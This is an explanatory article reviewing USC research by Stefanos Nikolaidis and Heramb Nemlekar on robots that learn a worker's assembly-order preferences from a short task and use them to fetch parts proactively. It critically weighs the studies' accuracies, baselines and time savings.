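# Stefanos Nikolaidis's work on transferring human preferences for proactive robot assistance

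## Why learn a worker's preferences from a different task?

In proactive robot assistance, a robot predicts what a person will do next and starts to help before the person asks. In assembly work, the robot mostly fetches parts and tools from storage while the person does the skilled work at the bench. Stefanos Nikolaidis, Heramb Nemlekar and their colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) studied one way to make these predictions. Their robot observes a person doing a short task, infers how that person likes to order the work, and uses that preference to help with a longer task the person has not demonstrated.

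Fetching ahead saves waiting only if the robot guesses the next step correctly, and people build the same object in different orders. *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds*, a USC news article (Dawson, 2023), explains that some people start with the hardest parts to get them over with, while others start with the easiest to save energy. Some steps have to come in a set order, since a worker must insert a bolt before tightening it. The worker chooses the rest, and "preference" here means the order in which a person likes to do the steps.

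A reactive robot does not have to guess what the worker will do next. In the experiments in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023), it stays in its starting position until the worker selects the parts and sends a command, so the worker has to wait each time it fetches them. The proactive robot predicts the worker's next action and reaches for the parts in advance. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, place this system at the middle of three levels of assistance, where the robot knows the goal but has to infer how the person will pursue it. At the highest level, the robot does not know the goal either. They measure a robot's usefulness as the value it adds minus the burden it adds, compared with the person working alone. A wrong guess counts against the robot because the person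 then spends effort undoing or redoing things.

People may like a robot that takes the initiative even when it slows them down. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) had 18 people build a seven-layer coloured tower from memory under three conditions: alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with a robot that brought bricks and pointed out errors without being asked. The job took longer with a robot's help, yet 67% of the participants preferred the proactive robot. Time saved and satisfaction should therefore be measured separately.

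Nikolaidis founded USC's Interactive and Collaborative Autonomous Robotics lab in 2018, according to the ICAROS Lab's *ICAROS Group Members* page. Nemlekar, the lead author of the preference papers, was then a doctoral student there and is now an assistant professor of mechanical engineering at California State University, Northridge, according to the university's *Heramb Nemlekar* profile page. In an interview with Tech Briefs, Nikolaidis traced the idea to graduate school at MIT, where an advisor wanted furniture for the lab. A colleague with a background in mechanical engineering assembled a chair expertly, while Nikolaidis took longer, tried different things and ignored the directions. Both ended up with a chair, and Nikolaidis thought how useful it would be to have a robot hand over each tool at the right moment. Nikolaidis's aim is for robots to "not just do the optimal thing but to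 adapt to our preferences".

### Grouping earlier workers

Nikolaidis wanted robots to infer what workers need from prior knowledge. Having workers tell the robot was "not efficient", he said in an interview for Dawson (2021), *Need help building IKEA furniture?* In his lab's 2021 attempt, the prior knowledge came from other people. Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, sorted earlier workers into a few groups by how each had built a product, then matched each new worker to a group. Years before, Nikolaidis had helped to do something similar for a simple surface-refinishing job, grouping people by their individual actions in a single pass. Furniture is harder because two people can agree on the broad order of the work but differ in the details.

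The 2021 method distinguishes primary actions, which the worker must do, such as connecting a shelf to a board, from secondary actions, which support them and can be taken over by the robot, such as bringing the shelf. An event is a run of consecutive primary actions that need the same set of secondary actions. For example, connecting all the shelves one after another is a single event, whichever shelf comes first, because the robot brings shelves throughout.

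Grouping then happens in two stages. The first compares the order of events, and the second compares the order in which people need the parts within an event. Suppose worker A joins the boards and then adds the shelves, while B and C start with the shelves. The first stage groups B and C together and separates them from A, because they need boards along with their first shelves, whereas A already has the boards in place. But B fastens each shelf on one side before taking the next, while C fastens each shelf on both sides. After bringing a shelf, the robot should wait one step for B and three for C, so the second stage separates them. A single pass over individual actions would put all three in different groups and miss what B and C have in common.

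The algorithm measures how similar two sequences are by counting the edits that turn one into the other. An edit can add an element, delete one, or shift one into an empty neighbouring place. Because shifts are allowed, two workers who only swapped a pair of steps are rated as more similar than two who did different things. Hierarchical clustering joins similar sequences into larger and larger groups, and a standard score comparing the spread between groups with the spread inside them determines when to stop.

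A new worker's group comes from Bayes' rule. After each step the robot computes, for every group,

p(group | events so far) ∝ p(events so far | group) × p(group)

where p(group) is the group's share of all earlier workers in the groups, and p(events so far | group) is the fraction of its members who had started with the same events. Multiplied out, this is just a count: the robot picks the group in which the most people began as the new worker has begun, and chooses at random if there is a tie. It takes the most likely sequence in that group, reads off the coming event, and repeats the calculation inside the event to decide which part to bring. If the worker rejects the part and fetches another, the correction joins the record for the next prediction.

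The researchers tested the method on an IKEA bookcase with 17 parts and 32 connections. They recruited 20 people, and 18 finished. Participants practised the connections, planned their own sequence, and built the bookcase as fast as they could, with no instructions about order. The 32 connections can be made in more than 24! (about 6 × 10²³) orders, but 14 of the 18 people made all the connections between long and short boards in a row. Clustering the event sequences gave three main groups. Among people who attached all the shelves in a row, clustering separated those who finished one side first from those who worked on both sides at a time.

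To test accuracy, Nemlekar and colleagues left out one participant at a time, formed the groups from everyone else, and predicted the next secondary action at each step of the left-out participant's build.

| Basis for grouping | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual primary actions, one stage | 0.693 |
| Events, one stage | 0.796 |
| Events, then secondary actions within events | 0.820 |

Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.03), but most of the gain came from using events. The action-based method did badly after step 12, when most people turned to the shelves, because they picked shelves in different orders even though the robot's job was the same for all of them. The second stage made a difference only from step 18, when people began to attach the shelves in different ways. All the methods made errors where people with identical histories did different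 things next, and the new method also made errors on the few participants who fitted no group.

These scores are for predicting the robot's supporting action, not the person's next move. With 17 parts to fetch over 32 steps, the right action at 15 or more steps was to bring nothing. The 0.820 is therefore not directly comparable to the accuracies in the lab's later studies, which are for predicting what the person does.

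A second experiment, an online shelf-assembly game, tested whether the predictions save time. Twenty people played it first so that the researchers could learn the groups. Then 80 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played three times with help and three times without. Among the 52 who completed every round and the survey, the average time was 55.8 seconds with help and 66.9 seconds without, a saving of about a sixth (p = 0.036). However, some of the saving may come from having any assistant that fetches shelves, and the experiment had no condition to separate this from the benefit of knowing the player's preference.

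A physical robot arm also helped two people build the real bookcase, but this was a demonstration because COVID-19 restrictions had ruled out a full study. The researchers told the participants which orders to follow, and an experimenter typed each action into the system.

### When nobody has built the product before

Grouping saves a new worker from having to teach the robot, but it relies on demonstrations from earlier workers. By the 2021 paper's estimate, a task with n main preferences requires n × m earlier workers, where n is usually three to five and a larger m makes the matching more reliable. A furniture factory can collect those demonstrations, but a team assembling a custom satellite cannot, because it will build the satellite only once. In 2023, Nemlekar and colleagues addressed this case, aiming to help a worker during the first and only build.

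Two other remedies have similar problems. The worker could demonstrate the whole job in advance, but, as Nemlekar told Dawson, that would mean having to "assemble an entire airplane just to teach the robot your preferences". The robot could also start with a poor guess and let the worker correct it, but if the guess is bad enough, the worker will spend much of the job making corrections.

In *Improving Human-Robot Collaboration on Assembly Tasks by Anticipating Human Actions*, a poster for the project's funders, Nikolaidis and Gupta (2023) describe the lab's two approaches, which use similarities between users and similarities between tasks. In the second approach, the person does a short source task, and the robot uses what it learns there to help in a longer target task (the 2022 and 2023 papers call these the canonical task and the actual task). This approach doesn't require anyone to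 have built the target product before.

The 2021 paper had already raised the possibility of transferring a worker's preference to a slightly different job, such as a bookcase of another shape, by reusing the events that both jobs share. That works only if both jobs have shelves and boards. To transfer preferences between very different products, the lab needed to describe them without referring to particular parts. Nikolaidis told Tech Briefs that the team went back to research on the economy of human movement and on cognitive science to find out what people consider when they choose the order of steps, and settled on physical and mental workload as central factors. A preference for leaving tiring steps until last, for example, can apply to both a bookcase and an airplane.

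### Tasks, rewards and weights

Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, presented at the RO-MAN robotics conference in 2022. They describe each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one after another. The model has states (how far the assembly has got), actions (the steps still available), and a transition rule that gives the next state after each action. The transition rule also includes ordering constraints, such as inserting a bolt before screwing it in. In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any relevant history. The researchers therefore add the worker's last two actions to the state, so that it shows whether a step uses the same part as the step before.

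The last ingredient is a reward, a number for how much the worker likes being in a given state. The reward function is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s, which are measurable properties that exist in both tasks. One feature equals 1 if the latest step used the same part as the one before and 0 otherwise. Others depend on how much effort the step takes and how late in the job it comes. The weights w represent how much this worker cares about each feature. Someone with a weight of 2 on keeping the same part and 1 on keeping the same tool will change tools to stay with a part, other things being equal.

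In the model, people maximize the total reward over the whole task, so they may accept an unattractive step now for better ones later. Given the weights, value iteration computes the highest total reward still attainable from each state, and the robot predicts that the person will take the action that leads towards it.

The robot is not given the weights, though. It has to infer the reward function from the worker's sequence of actions alone, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. One of them sets every weight to zero, since a person with no preferences could have chosen any order.

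The USC group uses the solution of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method gives every possible sequence a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

P(sequence) = exp(w · f) / Z

where f is the sum of the features along the sequence and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm starts from some initial weights, computes the feature totals that the model expects, and compares them with the totals in the demonstration. It raises a weight if the person showed more of that feature than the model expected, lowers it if the person showed less, and repeats until the two match. Many probability distributions would match equally well. This one has the greatest entropy, which means that it favours no sequence more than the matching requires.

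Suppose a task allows three orders, in which the worker stays on the same part twice, once or never, and the number of stays is the only feature. With a weight of 0, each order has a probability of one third, and the expected number of stays is 1. A worker does the task twice, staying on the part twice the first time and once the second, for an average of 1.5. The algorithm raises the weight to about 0.83, where the expected number is also 1.5 and the three orders have probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. If the worker had stayed on the part twice both times, no finite weight would give an exact match, and the weight would keep rising until the algorithm stopped. A single demonstration can easily have this problem, so it shows the direction of a person's preference but much less about its strength.

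Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data. They assumed that the weights on features such as road type and turns didn't depend on the destination, so they used the same weights for every trip. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

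Preference transfer in assembly depends on a stronger version of that assumption. The taxi trips all used one road network, whereas the source and target tasks have different parts, actions and states. The robot learns w from the source task and uses the same w in the target task's reward function, where only φ(s) is new. The predictions will be accurate only if the features cover what the person cares about in the target task and the person weighs them much as in the source task.

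## Do preferences shown in a short task predict behaviour in a longer one?

Nemlekar and colleagues tested this assumption with real people in their RO-MAN study. The closest earlier work they knew of had transferred the preferences of a simulated person stacking coloured blocks.

Each participant did the source task once. The researchers used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer the person's weights from that demonstration, then applied the same weights to the target task. At each step of the target task, the model predicts the action with the highest long-term value. It does not discount later rewards, because participants planned the whole assembly before they started. Each prediction starts from the point the person has reached, so a wrong prediction at one step does not carry over to the next.

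### Six features

The researchers described each step by six features. Two concern the extra movement needed to change parts or tools. The other four concern effort and when it occurs in the job.

| Feature | Value for a step |
|---|---|
| Same part | 1 if the step uses the same part as the step before, otherwise 0 |
| Same tool | 1 if the step needs the same tool as the step before, otherwise 0 |
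| Early physical effort | (1 − ψ) × physical effort |
| Late physical effort | ψ × physical effort |
| Early mental effort | (1 − ψ) × mental effort |
| Late mental effort | ψ × mental effort |

Here ψ is the share of the task completed, from 0 to 1. Using a share instead of a step count lets "late" mean the same thing in a short task and a long one. The effort features came partly from pilot studies and partly from an experiment in which some people picked up the nearest object first to reduce their mental load, even though this took more physical effort in the end.

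To see how the weights determine an order, suppose a task has three jobs, a, b and c, with efforts of 1, 2 and 4, and the worker does one each at ψ = 0, 0.5 and 1. Jobs a and c use the same part. The worker cares only about leaving effort until late and staying on the same part.

- Order abc has a late-effort total of 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 5 and never stays on the same part, so it scores 5 × w(late).
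- Order bac has a late-effort total of 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 4.5 and stays on the same part once, so it scores 4.5 × w(late) + w(part).

The other four orders always score lower than at least one of abc and bac, so the best order changes from abc to bac once the same-part weight exceeds half the late-effort weight. If the late-effort weight is 2, the change happens when the same-part weight passes 1. Workers with same-part weights of 1.1 and 5 would then both choose bac, so the robot could mistake one for the other and still predict the order each chooses in this task.

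The early and late features also overlap. For any step, they add up to the step's effort ε, since (1 − ψ)ε + ψε = ε. The worker has to do every step, so the early and late totals add up to the same number, 7 in the example, in any order. This means that raising the early weight by 1 has the same effect on the preferred order as lowering the late weight by 1. The six weights therefore describe four preferences: whether to stay on a part, whether to keep a tool, when to do the physically hard steps and when to do the mentally hard ones.

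### The model aeroplane study

In the target task, participants assembled a radio-controlled model aeroplane. The task had 17 steps, some of them repeats, such as screwing on each of four propellers, and took 8.81 minutes on average. The source task had six steps and took 3.83 minutes.

The researchers designed the source task by hand so that people would have to reveal their preferences. Four of its steps cover the combinations of high and low physical and mental effort. Screwing in a short bolt takes little of either, while a long bolt takes more physical effort. Threading a wire through three small spacers takes concentration, and threading a long wire through six takes both. The task also includes two parts that are each used in at least two steps, and two steps that need the screwdriver, so a person can choose whether to keep using the same part or tool.

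Nineteen graduate students at USC each did both tasks, and the researchers varied which came first. Before each task, the researchers showed participants every action in a random order, let them try each one once, and asked them to rate how much physical and mental effort it took. Participants then had five minutes to plan the fastest order of actions. After the build, they explained their choices. The researchers called the tasks A and B and did not mention that they would use one to predict the other. No robot helped with either task, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with the recorded builds.

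| Basis for prediction | Mean accuracy | Steps predicted correctly, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among available actions | 0.543 | 9.2 |
| Random weights on the six features | 0.828 | 14.1 |
| The person's own weights from the source task | 0.866 | 14.7 |

Each person's own weights predicted their actions significantly better than choosing actions at random (p < 0.001) or using random weights (p = 0.008). They also predicted the first action correctly for 11 of the 19 people. Guessing at random among the three possible actions would get 11 or more right only about 2.4% of the time.

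### How much of the accuracy is personal?

Random weights already give an accuracy of 0.828, so knowing the individual accounts for only a small part of the difference between 0.543 and 0.866. Personal weights add 3.8 percentage points, or about 0.65 of a step in a 17-step task. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6.5 points, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

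Random weights do so well because the task leaves few real choices. Ordering rules exclude some actions, and few options remain towards the end. The features narrow the predictions further, because any model with positive weights on keeping the same part and tool will predict that someone who has just screwed on one propeller will screw on another, as many people do.

Later simulations support this reading. Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, found that predictions stayed fairly accurate even when the source task revealed little about a simulated person's weights. They explained that many simulated people with different weights chose identical sequences, and that the ordering rules forced others to take the same action at particular points. The choice of source task mattered more as the target tasks grew longer.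 Knowing a person's weights might therefore help prediction more in a long, loosely constrained assembly than it did on the model aeroplane.

The gain is also uneven across steps. At the first step, the personal weights were right for 58% of people, while both baselines were right one time in three. That difference, about 0.25 of a step, is nearly two fifths of the total gain of 0.65 steps. Better prediction at the first step is useful because the robot has not yet seen the person do anything in the target task.

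However, the study did not compare personal weights with a single average model for everybody. If most people like to stay on the same part and leave hard steps until late, a robot could skip the source task, give everyone weights that reflect those preferences, and perhaps predict just as well. The first-action result has the same weakness. If 11 people began with the same action, a robot that always predicted that action would also have been right 11 times.

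The random-weights baseline cannot rule this out. Its score of 0.828 is an average over many random sets of weights, including some that few people would share. At least one fixed set must do as well as that average, and a well-chosen set could do considerably better. The researchers could have tested this by predicting each participant's actions from the average source-task weights of the other 18. The lab had run this kind of test before. In 2021, Nemlekar and colleagues predicted each bookcase builder's actions from other people's builds.

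Swapping weights between participants would have been another informative test. If the robot predicted Ann's actions as well from Ben's source task as from Ann's own, it would be learning about people in general from the source task. The 2022 results show that personal weights work better than arbitrary ones, but not that a person's own weights work better than someone else's.

### What the robot already knew about the target task

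Although the robot had no demonstration of the target task, participants had practised and rated every action in it, and the model used their ratings as the effort values. A weight on late physical effort can't predict a person's behaviour without data on which steps that person finds physically hard. In the source task, even participants who did the steps in the same order ended up with different weights because they had rated the effort differently.

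The random weights were applied to the same target-task features, so the ratings alone do not explain the 3.8 points. But the need for ratings limits the practical value of the 0.866 accuracy for a custom satellite, where practising and rating every action could take much of the time that transfer is supposed to save. Nemlekar and colleagues left estimating effort automatically to future work.

Asking about effort may also have influenced the results. The researchers deliberately did not tell participants to consider effort when planning, but participants had just filled in a questionnaire about it. Participants also explained their reasons after the first task, before starting the second. Both steps could have encouraged them to think more about effort and be more consistent than they would be if the two jobs were weeks apart.

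Other methods need different information about the new task. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot learns from labelled demonstrations to recognize styles of doing a task, then labels demonstrations of a new task itself. During use, the person tells the robot which style to follow. Someone still has to provide the new demonstrations, and they must contain the requested styles. The USC method needs no demonstrations of the new task, but it has to infer what the person wants.

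The lab used the same two tasks again in 2023, with 18 participants and a robot fetching the parts. Predictions from the transferred weights alone had an accuracy of 0.769. The drop from 0.866 is hard to interpret because the set-up differed. Nemlekar and colleagues concluded that transfer alone was not enough for very accurate predictions, and had the robot update the weights during the work. That study had no average-person baseline either.

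### Two failures

Nemlekar and colleagues describe two participants whose behaviour shows how transfer can go wrong. One liked to keep working on the same part and to leave physically hard steps until late. The model correctly predicted 15 of this person's 17 actions in the target task. It made both errors because it had also inferred a preference for leaving mentally demanding steps until late. At the start of the aeroplane assembly, it predicted that the person would insert the main wing, which was physically hard but would let them do mentally easy steps early. The person screwed on a propeller instead.

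The researchers say this person's preference did not carry over, and attribute this to human variability. But their own explanation suggests that the person may never have had the preference. The last three steps of the person's source-task order were more mentally demanding than the first three, and the algorithm treated that as a choice. Such coincidences are hard to avoid with one demonstration of six steps. If this explanation is right, the robot needs better evidence from the source task, such as a second demonstration or a task that separates the two kinds of effort more clearly.

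The other participant liked to do mentally demanding steps first. The model correctly predicted the first action, which was the most mentally demanding one available. Later it predicted that the person would screw on the propeller hub, but the person did an easier step and left the hub until the end. Based on the participant's written comments, the researchers suspected the person feared that the propellers would break if attached before the remaining work was done. None of the six features covers fragility, so even knowing this person's six weights perfectly would not have helped. The researchers proposed that a robot should detect such cases and ask the person.

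### Would preferences transfer outside assembly?

After the 2023 study, Nikolaidis told Dawson, "I expect similar findings in other applications as well," and gave preparing a meal, rearranging furniture and repairing a house as examples. At that point the lab had tested one source task and one target task. Both involved inserting and screwing parts at a workbench, and the researchers had designed the source task with the target in mind.

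A habit from one activity may be a poor guide to behaviour in a very different one. *Does precrastination explain why some observers are suboptimal in a visual search task?* examined the tendency to start or finish something early even when this takes extra effort. More than half of the participants showed this tendency by picking up the nearer bucket first, but the researchers found no consistent relationship between the habit and how efficiently people did a visual search. This result is not evidence against the aeroplane study, because two assembly jobs have much more in common than searching and carrying do.

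A more direct comparison comes from exoskeletons, motorized devices worn to help a joint move. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) studied which settings people prefer, such as how strongly the device pushes and when. They asked whether a person's answers in one condition, such as a particular walking speed, could reduce the number of settings the person has to try in another.

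The researchers compared three ways of learning one person's preferences. Separate learning starts afresh in each condition. Pooled learning, the closest of the three to the USC group's unchanged weights, assumes that the person values a setting equally in every condition. The researchers' own method links the conditions, sharing more information between similar ones than between dissimilar ones. The strength of each link is exp(−½(d/ℓ)²), where d is the distance between two conditions on a scale from 0 to 1 and ℓ sets how quickly the link weakens with distance. The simulations used ℓ = 0.5, so with five evenly spaced conditions the link is 0.88 between neighbours and 0.14 between the two extremes.

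The simulations used 180 invented preference problems. When preferences changed smoothly between conditions and the simulated person tried five settings in each, the new method's estimates had a correlation of 0.611 with the true preferences, compared with 0.567 for pooled learning and 0.441 for separate learning. The researchers then made preferences in different conditions unrelated. Averaged over different amounts of feedback, the new method's correlation was now 0.123 lower than that of separate learning. This is called negative transfer, where using information from other conditions makes the estimates worse.

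The human data came from nine healthy adults. Six wore an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds, and six wore an elbow exoskeleton while lifting different loads after different amounts of exercise. Three people did both. Baek and colleagues estimated each person's preferences in each condition from all of that person's answers, and used these estimates as a reference. On average, preferences were more alike in similar conditions. They then tested how closely each method could match the reference from only five trials per condition. The pooled figures below are calculated from the differences they report.

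| Method | Correlation with reference, ankle | Correlation with reference, elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| Pooled learning | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Sharing by similarity | 0.720 | 0.526 |

Assuming that preferences stayed the same across conditions gave no advantage at the ankle and made results worse at the elbow. Sharing information between conditions according to their similarity helped at both joints. Learning each condition separately would have needed about eight trials per condition at the ankle and six at the elbow to match it. The benefit of sharing shrank as people gave more answers, and by 20 trials separate learning was slightly ahead at the elbow.

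These human results are less secure than the simulated ones because the researchers knew the true preferences only in simulation. For human participants, they used a model's estimates as the reference. A different measure also changes part of the ranking. After five trials, pooled learning predicted held-back elbow answers better than sharing by similarity did. The researchers analysed previously recorded answers, so no participant used an exoskeleton that chose its settings by the new method.

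The study gives Nikolaidis's expectation limited support. A person's preferences in one condition can help predict their preferences in a similar one, but treating the two as identical can do harm. However, participants did not have to choose the order of any steps, and each comparison stayed within one activity. Walking at two different speeds involves much more similar conditions than assembling a model aeroplane and cooking a meal.

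## How does the robot correct a wrong preference, and does its help pay off?

A robot that treats a preference from one task as fixed will keep making the same mistakes if the person's priorities differ in the next task. In their 2023 study, Nemlekar and colleagues therefore used the weights from the source task only as a starting estimate. The robot uses its current weights to predict each action in the target task. It corrects the weights only when a prediction is wrong, before predicting the next action.

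### Correcting the weights during the build

The correction has four steps.

1. The robot measures how far off it was. It takes the action the person has just done, finds the step at which it had expected that action, and counts the steps between the two.
2. If the gap is three steps or fewer, the robot keeps its existing features. If the gap is larger, it shows the person a prepared list of other features and asks whether one of them mattered. If the person picks one, the robot adds it to the reward function with a random weight. The person can also pick none.
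3. The robot puts together a set of complete action sequences. Each starts with everything the person has done so far and continues with a simulated remainder, in which the robot assumes that the person will finish the job as its old weights predict.
4. The robot runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on these sequences, starting from its current weights, and then recomputes its predictions.

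The robot has to simulate the rest of the job because a few early actions are weak evidence of how someone will order the remaining ones. The simulation also preserves the parts of the old estimate that the person has not yet contradicted. The robot keeps a single set of weights, not a probability for every possible set, so that it can update them while the person works.

In the earlier example, jobs a, b and c have efforts of 1, 2 and 4, and a and c use the same part. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 2 on late effort and 0.5 on staying on the same part. Order abc scores 10 and bac scores 9.5, so the robot expects a first, but the worker does b. The robot had expected b at the second step, so the gap is one step and it doesn't ask the worker anything. With its old weights, doing a and then c scores highest after b, so it completes the sequence as bac.

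This sequence stays on the same part once, compared with the model's average of 0.46 under the old weights. Its late-effort total is 4.5, slightly below the model's average of 4.67. The algorithm therefore raises the same-part weight and lowers the late-effort weight until bac ranks above abc.

However, the worker has only done b so far. The same-part weight rose because of two consecutive jobs on the same part, which came from the robot's guess about the remaining jobs. If the worker started with b for some other reason, the robot has inferred a preference the worker may not have.

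### Tests with simulated workers

The researchers first tested each part of the system on 20 simulated users, with a six-action source task, a ten-action target task and three features. They set the users' weights by hand because random weights produced only a few distinct preferences.

When the users kept the same preferences in both tasks, a robot that started from the transferred weights had an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one that started from random weights (p = 0.003). Both robots updated their weights during the task. The researchers then reversed the preferences by subtracting each weight from 1, so that a weight of 0.9 became 0.1. The transferred start was then no better than a random one, but updating raised its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.69 (p < 0.001). In these simulations, a misleading start therefore did little lasting harm as long as the robot updated its weights.

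To test how the robot handles a missing feature, the researchers hid one of the three features from it during the source task. In one case, adding the feature back during the target task raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.66. The robot added the right feature automatically whenever the gap exceeded the threshold, so no simulated person had to choose it.

When the simulated users cared about only two features, a robot that added an irrelevant third without checking the size of its error made worse predictions than one that waited until its error was large. This is probably because each extra feature gives the algorithm another way to explain a short sequence, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for a preference.

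### Building the aeroplane with a robot arm

Eighteen graduate students at USC did the source task once, with a reactive robot fetching the parts. They then assembled the model aeroplane twice, once with a reactive robot and once with a proactive one. The researchers varied which came first. As in the 2022 study, participants practised the steps, rated the effort and planned their order beforehand.

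Participants ordered parts on a screen. The proactive robot started reaching for parts before they were ordered, and it also showed its predicted action on the screen with those parts already selected. If the guess was right, the person only had to confirm it. If it was wrong, the person selected other parts, and the arm went back to its starting position before reaching for them, so a wrong guess took longer than no guess.

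| Measure | Reactive robot | Proactive robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent waiting for parts | 183.6 s | 174.3 s | < 0.001 |
| Fluency of the teamwork (1–7) | 4.97 | 5.72 | 0.053 |
| Robot's contribution (1–7) | 3.33 | 4.20 | 0.021 |
| Robot's intelligence (1–7) | 3.42 | 5.44 | 0.001 |

Waiting time fell by 9.4 seconds (about 5%), or roughly half a second for each of the 17 steps. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6 to 13.2 seconds, so the saving is probably real but small.

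The total build times, 587.5 and 593.2 seconds, were not significantly different. Nemlekar and colleagues attribute this to large variation in how long the participants, who were not skilled assembly workers, took to do each operation. The standard errors imply that the standard deviation of build times between people was more than 100 seconds. The possible saving was also small, since the total would have fallen by only 1.6% even if every second of reduced waiting had shortened the build.

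Trust did not differ significantly either. The researchers think this is because both robots waited for confirmation, so neither delivered a wrong part and participants saw no serious failure that could have lowered their trust.

The large difference in perceived intelligence is partly due to the questions. Participants rated whether the robot "accurately anticipated my actions" and whether it understood their preferred sequence. A reactive robot is not designed to do either, so it was bound to score badly.

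In their written comments, 14 of the 18 participants preferred the proactive robot. Some liked that it moved to the right place, while others mentioned needing fewer clicks or not having to remember what came next. The last two benefits come from the screen rather than the arm, so a robot that displayed its prediction but never moved early might have pleased some participants just as much. The study did not test this.

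The study found less waiting, but no significant improvement in total time or trust. In USC's more optimistic news article about the study, Dawson quotes Nemlekar as saying that fetching tools ahead of time can help people "finish the assembly much faster", and that such robots could "save time and even build trust".

The source task also takes the worker about four minutes, not counting the time to practise and rate the steps. With half a second less waiting per step, the target task would need more than 400 steps to make up for those four minutes. It would need fewer if fetching took longer, as it might with parts stored across a factory floor, or if the worker could reuse one source task for several products.

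### How much did the transferred preference contribute?

To separate the effects of transfer and updating, the researchers ran different versions of the system on the recorded builds.

| Starting weights | Updates during the build | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the source task | Yes | 0.818 |
| Random | Yes | 0.792 |
| From the source task | No | 0.769 |

The "around 82% accuracy" in Dawson's article comes from the first row. Most of that accuracy does not depend on the source task, because a robot with random starting weights reached 79.2% by learning during the build.

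Starting with preferences transferred from the source task raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points (p = 0.048), or less than half a step in a 17-step task. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test statistic, runs from just above zero to about 5 points. Updating the preferences raised accuracy by 4.9 points (p = 0.015), or about 0.8 of a step. A robot that skipped the source task and corrected itself was slightly more accurate than one that used the source task and never updated, although the researchers did not report a test of that difference.

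The live study compared a proactive robot with a reactive one, so the reduction in waiting time is not evidence that transfer works. A proactive robot with random starting weights would also have predicted most steps correctly, and nobody measured how much waiting that robot would have saved.

A rough calculation suggests that transfer's contribution was small. If a wrong guess loses as much time as a right guess saves, the extra 2.6 points account for about 0.8 of the 9.4 seconds. If it loses three times as much, they account for about 3.6 seconds.

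Another weakness of using recorded builds is that the person in the recording cannot react to a different robot. Patel and Chernova found that some robots that looked good against fixed human behaviour did much worse when a simulated person adapted to them, and in some cases added more work than they saved. Their robots had to work without being given a goal, which is harder than helping with a known assembly.

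A similar problem could still have affected the aeroplane study. The proactive robot's screen showed its guess before the person chose, so anyone who followed the suggestion would have made the guess look correct. Participants had already planned their order, which probably limited this effect. A live comparison between transferred and random starting weights would have avoided the problem and shown how much waiting time transfer saves.

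### Asking about a missing feature

The main study gave the robot little chance to ask about features. The prepared list contained one extra feature, the space that an action's parts take up. Seven of the 18 participants said they had considered space, but it changed the order enough to exceed the three-step threshold for only four of them.

Nemlekar and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 10 new students. They moved "same part" from the robot's initial features to the list of features the robot could ask about. They also let participants keep tools at the bench. In the main study, participants had to return a tool unless the next action needed it, so they often had to choose between staying on a part and keeping a tool. Removing that conflict made more participants consider staying on the same part.

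Each participant worked with two proactive robots, both of which updated their weights. The robot that could also add features had an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the other (p = 0.006), a difference of about 2.2 steps in a 17-step build. One participant began by attaching the propellers one after another, and the robot made a wrong prediction at the second step. When the robot asked, the participant chose "keeping the same part", and at step seven the robot correctly predicted that they would continue working on the main wing.

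This gain is much larger than the one transfer produced, but the researchers had designed the follow-up to make the missing feature important. They removed a feature they already knew many people cared about, then gave the robot a list that included it, with its values already worked out for every step. The result shows that asking works when the right feature is on the list. Asking would not have helped the participant in the 2022 study who seemed worried about breaking the propellers, unless somebody had thought of fragility beforehand and rated each step for it.

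### Later work on changing partners and on when to ask

The 2023 robot fits one set of weights to everything the person has done so far, so it could be slow to notice if they change their approach halfway through. Nikolaidis and researchers at several other universities later addressed changing partners in a cooking video game. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) had computer players play the game together, sorted their behaviour into strategies, and trained an agent to respond to each.

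During a game, each strategy predicts the partner's next action. The agent lowers the weight of strategies that predicted badly, and responds to the strategy with the highest weight. It then redistributes a little weight among all K strategies:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α / K

Here α is a small number that sets how much weight the agent shares out. With four strategies and α = 0.1, no weight can fall below 0.025, so the agent never rules a strategy out completely. Suppose the partner switches to a low-weight strategy that gives each of their new actions a probability of 0.8, while the other three strategies give it 0.1. If the agent multiplies each strategy's weight by that strategy's probability before sharing, the new strategy takes the lead after about two actions. Without sharing, its weight could have become so small during a long game that it would need many more actions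 to take the lead.

To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's partner with a different computer player halfway through a game. A version without weight sharing failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

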